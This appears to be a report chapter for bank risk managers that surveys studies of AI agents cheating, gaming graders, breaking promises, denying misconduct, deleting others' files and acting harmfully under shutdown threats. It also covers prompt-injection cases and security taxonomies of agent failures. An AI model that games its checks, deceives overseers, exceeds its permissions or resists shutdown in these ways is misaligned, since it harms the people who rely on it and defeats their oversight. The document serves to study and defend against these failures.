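The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The experiment had four steps.

1. *Reward.* The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else.
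2. *Training.* The agent plays many different computer-generated levels, but the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall.
3. *Changed test.* The researchers move the coin to random places that the agent can reach. The agent still avoids the enemies, but it generally ignores the coin and runs to the end of the level.
4. *Varied training.* The researchers train new agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels makes agents much better at going for the coin, and more variety helps further.

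The reward was correct throughout. In training, the goals "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues counted a run as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent missed the coin and still reached the end of the level. They treated dying or getting stuck as a failure of skill.

In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra ones. A lending agent could fail in a similar way. If missing documents held up most loans during its training, it might keep asking customers for documents long after it had enough to decide.

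It is unclear how much training variety is enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. This suggests that a tester need not foresee every condition. But when Langosco and colleagues tried a maze game, agents kept using location as a guide until the goal had appeared over quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different remedy, in which an agent kept learning on the changed levels without reward information and correctly went for the coin.

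A log of the original agent would show only permitted moves, and its scores on familiar levels would be excellent. The fault appears only when someone moves the coin. The equivalent test for the bank's fraud agent that learned to block foreign payments would be to give it a batch of domestic frauds.

### A model that followed its grader

Language models learn partly from a grader, an automated process that scores their answers during training. A model might learn to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader scores highly. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell these two goals apart by watching the model, just as nobody could tell "get the coin" from "go right".

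*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and manuals. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. A second set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and asked both copies to write code.

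If the first copy used double quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 50-point gap would mean that the model tended to follow the grader. The opposing preference is essential because, without it, a model whose only goal was to please its developers might treat the grader's preference as theirs.

The researchers applied this method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early versions to the late ones. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the later versions were probably not just better at absorbing the documents.

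The researchers also tested honesty, because the use of quotation marks is harmless. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faces a coding task that it can complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference to the grader's.

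| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues measured the gaps for quotation marks and other coding styles in log-odds, a scale that accounts for how little room a rate near 0% or 100% has to move. On that scale, the gap for broken promises would be about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

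The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped breaking promises when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, but not when it believed that OpenAI's leadership did.

The same pattern appeared in a test where the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. That test comes from a September 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train models not to scheme. Højmark and colleagues report that this training generalised much less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

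These results come from a single training run, unfinished models and mostly short coding tasks, so they do not show how the released o3 behaved. When the researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party. But for a model trained to please users, three of the four tests pointed slightly towards the grader instead.

In the promise test, a log would show an ordinary call to a tool the agent could use. The promise would be in the conversation with the supervisor, so someone would have to read the two records together to see that anything was wrong.

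### How often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, where cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The tracker covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

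The table shows some of the results. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
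| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A security log would show a large deletion by an agent whose job was to delete files. A reader of the log would also have to know who needed the file to recognise the harm.

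The choice of model clearly matters a great deal, and a bank could act on that without understanding why the models differ. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning for more serious settings. But a good score in one setting may not carry over to another. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. These results do not contradict Gray Swan's, since the model and tasks were different, but they are a reason not to treat 0.8% as a general rate of misbehaviour.

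Cheating is also easy to undercount. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so someone who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated their skill. Telling the models not to cheat and warning them of the consequences cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

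### How cheating spreads between agents

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, whereas companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, a test for a program that adds two numbers might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail that test, but an agent could cheat by writing one that returns 5 when given 2 + 2 and adds correctly otherwise. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

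In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. An automatic check usually marked each piece of work that passed the visible tests as "accepted", including the faulty piece. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
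|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents seem to have taken the acceptance partly as permission to cheat. When Vaid told single agents only that the system accepts work that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had seen no cheat to copy. But agents could also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why many copied a cheat even after the reviewer had rejected it.

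Cheating carried over to new tasks only in some conditions. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of this difference disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem spread from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

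Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. For another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The 94% is therefore strong evidence that cheating can spread, but it does not show how often this happens in companies.

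The log would be misleading here because it would record each successful cheat as accepted work. Société Générale's control teams were similarly reassured by matching records. The same problem could arise among a bank's reconciliation agents if one of them balanced an account with an invented entry and the shared worklist showed the job as complete. An investigator who found that entry would need to check the agent that made it and every agent that had seen it.

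An honest agent's warning in the team's chat helped much more if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% for a cheat that the system had already accepted.

### Deception and harmful choices under pressure

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also compared what agents did with what they admitted, testing five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. According to CyberScoop, fewer than half called the rule-breaking "wrong" when a user challenged them, and more capable models were not more likely to cheat.

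A security log would be more useful in these tests. Some models attacked unrelated systems or gave themselves extra privileges, which security teams already look for. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further tests in which an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code. The log would not show an agent's denial of cheating, which appears only in the conversation, but it would contain the evidence needed to disprove it.

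Other experiments test whether an agent under pressure will act harmfully to avoid failing. Anthropic published an influential one in June 2025, with three scenarios. In *AM-BENCH*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise those scenarios for being contrived and for putting the agent under immediate time pressure. They wrote 35 new ones without that time pressure.

Their design borrows from the fraud triangle, a criminological theory that people commit fraud when they face pressure, have an opportunity and can justify the act. For agents, the researchers replaced the pressure with five kinds of threat, such as a planned shutdown, a change of goal or the loss of a useful tool. They wrote one scenario for each threat in each of seven industries, including finance. The agent gets a few simple office tasks and discovers the threat and the opportunity while reading its email. Another AI model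 then judges whether the agent took a harmful action.

Zhang and colleagues ran each of ten models 25 times on every scenario, for a total of 875 runs per model. Results differed between models by up to 62 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved worst, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was near zero under every kind of threat. None of the ten is among the newest models, but the low rates Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 also suggest that developers can make such behaviour rare, at least on tests.

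A log of an AM-Bench run would show an office agent reading and sending email. Whether a message was harmful would depend on what it said and whether it was true.

### Contrived scenarios, recognisable tests and the word "deceive"

One objection to these experiments is that researchers design them to make misbehaviour tempting. This is a good reason not to read 94% or 62.8% as a rate for ordinary work, but a weaker reason to doubt that such behaviour happens at all, because people have also seen it outside the laboratory. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly went against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and gave false information or concealed something.

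A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 unverified reports from users. An AI model sorted them into categories and rated 79% as causing negligible or minor harm. Destructive actions appear in 17.2% of the reports and "overeagerness" in 43.4%, but unauthorised access in only 6.6%. If those proportions are even roughly right, a team that checks security logs mainly for unauthorised access would miss most of what users complain about.

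Another objection is that models may recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model treats a statement about its grader as a trap and chooses the answer it expects the testers to want. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test will look safer than it is, while one that plays along with an obvious story may look less safe. To reduce this problem, Højmark and colleagues taught the beliefs through training instead of stating them in the task, Zhang and colleagues left the threats for the agent to find, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private. These measures help, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that their method will keep working on models that can notice that their beliefs have been changed. Audits of real work avoid much of the problem because the situation is not staged.

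A third objection is that saying a model "deceives" or "schemes" seems to credit it with an intention, and its written reasoning is not reliable evidence of one. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim that it will act on later. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, describes this as largely theoretical at present. News coverage such as *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) uses "deception" for behaviour that may not be deceptive.

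The objection is fair, but the main findings do not depend on intent. Højmark and colleagues define following the grader by how much behaviour changes when a belief changes. Vaid relies more on changing the labels in the record than on the agents' stated reasons.

The right fix can still depend on what the agent understood. Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes took harmful actions without showing full awareness of the threat, the opportunity or the wrongdoing. Clearer information might be enough for an agent that didn't understand the situation, but one that knows an action is wrong and takes it anyway may need to be retrained or replaced.

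### Signals that reveal these failures

Three kinds of evidence exposed the failures in these experiments, and a security log supplies only part of what they require.

| Signal | Failures it exposed | What a bank needs besides the log |
|---|---|---|
| Tests under changed conditions | The CoinRun agent's wrong goal, and o3's tendency to follow the grader | Test cases in which the intended goal and a likely substitute lead to different actions |
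| Comparing reports with actions | Broken promises, and denials of cheating | The agent's reports and promises, stored where someone can match them to the log |
| Audits of outcomes | Cheated passes on programming and cybersecurity tasks | A person or an independent check that can recognise a correct result |

Security teams probably collect the record of actions already, but the other items usually belong to model testers and the business departments. Outcome audits also need a reliable way to spot cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and builds detectable shortcuts into tasks so that software can tell when an agent takes one. A bank could similarly add a few invented complaints that clearly do not deserve a refund.

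The bank could also borrow the idea behind the o3 experiment by giving two copies of the refund agent the same complaints, telling one that its resolution rate matters and the other that an auditor will check every refund. If the first copy pays out far more, the measure of success is probably causing the refunds. The result would be suggestive at best, because the agent might recognise the test.

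Checking real refunds is simpler, and a small sample can be enough when the failure is common. In the earlier example, a third of the money the refund agent paid out was unjustified. If the refunds are about the same size, a random sample of 20 would miss the problem only about three times in 10,000. Rare failures are much harder to catch this way. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of its tasks, a sample of 20 would contain no cheating about 85% of the time, and the bank would have to check more than 370 tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

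## Security taxonomies that have added behavioural failures

Some security practitioners have revised their risk taxonomies in response to the same incidents and experiments. OWASP, Microsoft and Cisco each publish a taxonomy of what can go wrong with AI agents, and all three now include failures that can occur without an attacker. The taxonomies differ in how clearly they separate those failures from attacks.

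### OWASP's ten entries

OWASP is an open community of software security practitioners, best known for its top-ten lists of security risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models already had an entry for excessive agency (giving an AI system more power to act than it needs). In December 2025, OWASP added a list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it describes as covering the most critical "security risks" (OWASP, 2025). More than 100 people contributed. In the slide deck *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, names JPMorgan, ABN AMRO and the UK's FCA among the organisations consulted.

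The descriptions below draw on that deck and on the summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Instructions hidden in an email or document give the agent a new goal | Yes |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | No, an ambiguous request can be enough |
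| Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reuses or leaks credentials meant for another task | No |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tampered tool, prompt or plugin changes what the agent does | Yes |
| Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Usually |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content in the agent's memory steers its later decisions | Yes |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Yes |
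| Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads to others | No |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves a harmful action because the agent sounds convincing | Usually |
| Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose and acts on its own | No |

The two entries about an agent's goals are easy to confuse. Agent Goal Hijack covers only agents that somebody else has redirected. In Sotiropoulos's example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email thread, and a message hidden in the thread gets the assistant to send the conversation and its attachments to an outsider. The entry would cover a fraudster's email to the refund agent, but not the agent's resolution-rate goal, because the bank set that goal itself.

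The Rogue Agents entry is harder to interpret because descriptions of it give different causes. One of Sotiropoulos's slides, which uses wording from a draft of the list, refers to "compromised or malicious agents". Another refers to an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised", and lists repeated injections of hostile instructions, behavioural drift and compromised components as causes. The launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describes "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" without mentioning an attacker, and gives the Replit deletion as the example.

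PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's guide to the entry, offers a way to reconcile these versions. An attack may be the initial cause, but the entry covers how the agent behaves after it has departed from its purpose. Rogue Agents is therefore a category of event, whatever the cause, which makes it broad enough to include the refund agent. Zealynx, another security company, illustrates it with a customer-support agent that closes tickets after partial answers because its owner measures "tickets resolved". According to Aikido, OWASP's own examples include an agent that deletes backups to cut costs.

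The heading is so broad that a bank copying it into its risk register would have one row for both an agent with stolen credentials and an agent with a bad target, although the two need different controls. A reader who sees only the words "malicious or compromised" will probably leave out the refund agent. The six cyber agencies' guidance, which refers readers to OWASP, uses the term in that narrower sense.

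The entry does capture a problem that most security rules miss. Snyk's training course *Rogue agents* explains that each of a rogue agent's actions can look reasonable, so controls that check one action at a time will pass them all. Société Générale's control teams had the same difficulty with Kerviel.

### Microsoft's two pillars

Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, published its taxonomy in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team drew on its own tests, reviews by other Microsoft groups and interviews with outside developers.

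*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 16 security failures, which cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and 11 safety failures, which affect the responsible use of AI and typically harm users or society. It illustrates each with at least one scenario. Someone is attacking or cheating the system in 14 of the security failures and in none of the safety failures. Thirteen of the 27 failures in this first version therefore need no attacker, including bias, hallucinations and misunderstood instructions.

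The line between the pillars is less tidy for agents that take harmful actions with valid access.

| Scenario | Failure mode | Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| A manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee | Excessive agency | Security |
| A database is nearly full, and the agent deletes every existing entry to make room for new ones | Prioritization leading to user safety issues | Safety |
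| A user says "get rid of it" about one record, and the agent deletes the whole table | Misinterpretation of instructions | Safety |

By Microsoft's definitions, these placements could almost be reversed. Deleting a table makes its data unavailable, which is a security failure, while the dismissal mainly harms a person. Classifying the dismissal as a security failure makes some sense, because the agent had access to every function of the HR system and security teams manage access. But if a company gives each pillar to a different team, two teams will investigate very similar mistakes and neither will know the total.

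The taxonomy has no separate row for a wrong goal. Bryan and colleagues instead treat "agent misalignment", in which an agent pursues a purpose its user or creator did not want, as an effect of other failures. They accept that it can arise without an attack, through flaws in data or models. Yet among the failures they consider new to agents, they list misalignment as a possible effect of all six security failures and none of the four safety failures. The closest row for the refund agent is prioritisation, which covers an agent that puts its objective ahead of the safety of users or other systems. The refund agent costs the bank money but does not endanger users or other systems.

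### Seven additions from a year of attacks

Version 2.0 followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* lists seven new failure modes and gives four reasons for the update: the sudden popularity of open-source agents, security flaws in the software that connects models to tools, the arrival of agents that operate a computer through its screen, and twelve months of red-team work.

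| Addition | How it works |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Hostile instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions to gain more power |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Text or images on a screen contain instructions that a person would not notice |
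| Session context contamination | An adversary introduces data early in a session that biases later steps |
| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the standard ways of connecting agents to tools |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules |

None of the seven failures involves an agent that goes wrong on its own. The first six need an adversary. In the seventh, an agent could disclose its architecture to a harmless user who asked, but Microsoft includes this failure because the disclosure helps attackers plan.

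Red-team work is very good at showing that a particular attack succeeds. In a case study for the first version, Bryan and colleagues sent an email assistant one message telling it to forward all future correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant did so in four of ten later tests. When the researchers instructed it to check its memory before replying, the rate rose above 80%.

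A year of such tests also produced findings that apply beyond attacks. Microsoft's testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. People grew tired of repeated requests, or approved a series of steps that each looked harmless but together did damage. Microsoft now advises writing approval requests from the commands an agent is about to run, not from the agent's description of them. This safeguard would work equally well against an agent that misdescribes its plans without an attacker's help.

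But red-teamers play the attacker, so their method could hardly have found the refund agent's failure, which happens on ordinary complaints. The "very high frequency" that Microsoft reports for bypassing approval also refers to how often skilled testers exploited the weakness, not how often approval fails in normal use.

The change in method probably contributed to the one-sided additions, though the team may also have seen no need for more safety failures because the first version already had 11. Microsoft describes the first version as largely forward-looking and the second as based on what its testers observed. A team that records its own attacks will mostly record attacks, whereas people imagining how an agent might fail can think of a badly chosen goal just as easily. The early dominance of external fraud in banks' loss data had a similar cause.

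### Cisco's "Agentic Autonomy Failures"

Cisco, which makes networking and security products, went furthest. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) sets out the first version of its framework, which covered harmful outputs, tampering with models and data, manipulation of running systems, and risks from connected agents. About nine months later, Cisco merged two overlapping categories of attack and gave the freed number to a new top-level category, or "objective", called "Agentic Autonomy Failures". Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that an agent can now widen its own permissions, replace its goal or game the measure of its success. The new category has three techniques, divided into eight subtechniques.

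| Technique | What the agent does | Possible example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive Agency | Skips a required approval, or uses tools or permissions outside its task | An agent that may only propose refunds pays them |
| Goal Drift | Adds unauthorised work, substitutes another goal, or erodes its own limits over a long session | An agent asked to list dormant accounts starts closing them |
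| Reward Hacking | Games a metric, gets round a check on its work, or takes a forbidden shortcut | The refund agent pays every complaint to raise its resolution rate |

Of all the categories in the three taxonomies, Reward Hacking fits the refund agent most clearly. It would also cover an agent that skips a reconciliation and reports it as passed.

Cisco separates these failures from attacks by the source of the agent's new direction. It calls the failure Goal Hijacking if a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduced that direction, and Goal Drift if investigators can identify no outside instruction. Cisco distinguishes the two because they need different controls. OWASP's Rogue Agents entry blurs this distinction.

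The rule depends on good records. If a bank deletes incoming emails after a week and investigates after a month, it will find no record of a fraudster's emailed instruction and may blame the agent. Agents can also be influenced without being instructed, as when Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Their behaviour fits Reward Hacking, but that label does not show that it spread through a shared record.

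Goal misgeneralisation still has no obvious place. "Drift" suggests that an agent once pursued the right goal and then stopped. The fraud agent that learned to block foreign payments has pursued the same goal since training, while the fraudsters have changed their behaviour.

A single label can leave out part of an incident. Cisco classifies the Replit deletion as Excessive Agency because the agent ignored an instruction to stop. That label does not cover the agent's false statement that the data was unrecoverable, which is apparently what Sotiropoulos and colleagues meant by "concealment". Cisco classifies the incident involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face as both Reward Hacking and Excessive Agency. It adds that, according to independent reviewers, many of the agents recognised that the activity was outside their task and carried on.

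### The new rows and the four checks

All three taxonomies at least partly pass the first check, because a risk manager can find a row in each for some behavioural failures. Security taxonomies therefore do not ignore these failures, but these three do less well on the remaining checks.

Cisco offers the most on evidence. It has written detailed specifications for an AI model to apply, with examples of what does and doesn't belong in each category. The model judges the agent's whole course of action instead of a single message. That suits the refund agent, but a general specification can't specify which customers deserved a refund. Cisco also recommends verifying outcomes independently, which is closer to what the bank needs.

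Ownership remains vague. Cisco tells governance leaders to name accountable owners before an agent gets access to important systems, but doesn't say who they should be. OWASP takes a stronger view in its 2026 report on agent security, arguing that safety and security can no longer belong to separate teams when agents act on live data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. No attacker was involved when the Replit agent deleted a database, but an attacker could have used the same permissions to delete it, so the same containment works against both dangers. This argument is persuasive for deletions, but even a merged team would need customer service to change the refund agent's target.

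One of Cisco's rules is particularly useful for counting incidents. If the owner fully restores the system after a failure, the bank may remove the label for a harmful outcome, but the violation stays in the audit and incident records. A correction by the user does not count as the agent correcting itself. Under this rule, Lemkin's recovered database would still count as an incident.

### Whether attack data keeps the rows thin

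A row in a taxonomy becomes useful as people attach cases, tests and controls to it. The rows that describe attacks are gaining this material quickly. Help Net Security reports that the 2025 edition of OWASP's report on agent security catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition catalogues vendor advisories, breaches and CVEs (records in a public register of software vulnerabilities). OWASP links prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that an agent reads, to six of its ten entries. Its quarterly roundups also collect security incidents and exploit disclosures, with CVE numbers where they exist.

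The refund agent's failure could never have a CVE number, because a CVE identifies a flaw in a particular product that other users may share and the maker can usually fix. The bank's choice of resolution rate is not a flaw in anyone's product, so no vendor will issue an advisory about it. The sources also lean towards coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks. Coding agents' failures tend to be deletions and break-ins, not slow losses of money.

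A framework from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera shows that good definitions do not solve this problem. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) includes harms without an adversary in its definition of safety. One of its examples is an assistant that is asked to plan a day efficiently and cancels a doctor's appointment. That kind of failure would appear in a benign run, but of the 10,796 research-agent runs released with the framework, only 400, under 4%, were benign. The rest tested attacks or defences against them.

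A security company can add a category on the basis of published incidents as well as attack data. Cisco illustrated its new category with two widely reported incidents, neither of which began with an outsider attacking the agent. However, published incidents provide little detail on failures that companies never notice.

### Commercial interests

Each of these taxonomies also helps to sell products. Cisco presents its framework alongside AI Defense, its product for protecting AI systems. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* matches OWASP's entries to features of Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. OWASP's list is free, but OWASP (2026) announced security vendors as new sponsors of the project behind it.

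Commercial interest could lead security vendors to list too many behavioural failures as easily as too few. Vendors whose products stop attackers have a reason to emphasise attackers. Conference slides from Cisco (2026) introduce the framework as a way of understanding "the adversary" and describe a detection engine that looks for malicious patterns. But a company that sells monitoring for agents gains a larger market if customers also worry about reward hacking, and Cisco later added behavioural failures. Commercial interest is more likely to distort the choice of remedy, because a vendor can sell a bank software that watches the refund agent but earns nothing when the bank changes the agent's target.

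The three taxonomies are also not fully independent. Two members of Microsoft's red team and one Cisco researcher sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list. One of the Microsoft members, Pete Bryan, also led Microsoft's taxonomy. Agreement among the three is therefore closer to one professional community's opinion than to three separate findings.

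## Taxonomies that separate causes from events, and a test on the same failures

An agent with stolen credentials and an agent with a badly chosen target would both fall under OWASP's Rogue Agents entry. Four other schemes separate such cases, each by a different rule.

### Four dividing rules

Operational risk specialists often record an incident's cause, event and impact separately. In *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, Politano (2026) applies this method to AI agents and argues that many AI risk registers list causes as if they were risks. Prompt injection, for example, is a cause, and the risk is what it leads to, such as an unauthorised payment.

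An incident may have several causes and several impacts, but Politano allows only one primary event, so that a bank does not count the same loss twice. He assigns technical causes to engineering and security teams, and events and impacts to the business. This leaves no one responsible for the bank's choice of resolution rate as the refund agent's target, which is a cause but not a technical one.

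He adds a rule to separate two events that are easy to confuse. An event is "unauthorised execution" if hostile input redirected the agent, and an "autonomous policy violation" if the agent overstepped its limits without being manipulated by an outsider. When the refund agent obeys a fraudster's hidden instructions, that is unauthorised execution. When it pays refunds without a valid claim to raise its resolution rate, that is a policy violation, provided the bank has a rule against such payments.

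This rule weakens the separation that Politano recommends, because he uses the presence of an attacker, which is part of the cause, to choose the event. In his conclusion, he also describes the risk as unauthorised execution whatever triggered it, which would group both versions of the refund case together. It would be more consistent to record one event for both, such as "refund without a valid claim", and to note the attacker under the cause.

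GovTech classifies failures by whether the cause was the agent itself, an outsider who manipulated it, or a tool or resource it relied on. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), the paper behind the scheme, also requires each entry in a risk register to include the part of the system that the risk comes from, such as the agent's memory or its ability to make payments, and at least one resulting hazard.

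GovTech classes some attacks as tool malfunctions. One of its examples is a hacked login service that leads a payment agent to approve fraudulent transactions. A bank that counted only "external manipulation" would therefore miss such attacks. GovTech also uses the refund agent as an example of agent failure, but none of its nine hazard categories clearly covers a company that simply loses money. GovTech warns that the list of hazards is incomplete.

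The MIT AI Risk Repository uses two classifications. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Their causal classification has three questions:

- Did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- Was the outcome intentional?
- Did it occur before or after deployment?

The fraudster's version of the refund case is intentional and caused by a human, while the version with the bad target is probably unintentional and caused by the AI. Both occur after deployment.

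The other classification sorts risks into 24 subdomains by the kind of hazard or harm. Saeri and colleagues looked for these 24 risks in company documents. The misalignment subdomain fits the refund agent well.

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) separates an agent's behavioural failures from cybersecurity risks by whether an attacker is involved. The method helps an organisation decide whether to deploy an agent, and it sorts the risks of each proposed use into seven domains. "AI Behavior & Authority" covers an agent that, without an attacker, reasons poorly, picks the wrong tool, drifts from its goal or attempts something unauthorised. "Cybersecurity" covers adversaries who compromise or misuse the agent. The other five domains are value to the organisation, safety and human impact, privacy, operational resilience, and legal and policy obligations.

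If one failure crosses several domains, Cuneo and colleagues keep it as a single linked scenario and choose a primary domain to decide who owns it. In their fictional bank, the service and payments departments own mistaken payments, and the security department owns hidden instructions in a bill. Cuneo and colleagues also define success more carefully than the refund agent's bank did. Unresolved conversations and repeat calls to correct errors do not count as completed tasks, and the total cost of each resolved request must not rise. The refund agent would probably fail the cost condition if the bank counted refunds as a cost.

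Nobody has yet tested whether AI-GRACE improves decisions, as its authors acknowledge.

### How many frameworks cover agents

A separate category for AI agents is still unusual. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares its categories with those in 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. Its category for agentic AI had a close match in five of them, a weaker match in two, including the EU's AI Act, and no match in 11. Security and misuse had close matches in 11, and bias and fairness in 12.

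These figures somewhat overstate the gap. Four of the 18 frameworks are engineering standards on transparency, privacy, bias or explainability, and a fifth is a vocabulary for data privacy, so nobody would expect them to cover agents. Without those five, six of the remaining 13 have no match. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also found no match in the MIT repository, but its multi-agent subdomain covers cascading failures, which they place under agentic AI. They work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, and disclose that interest.

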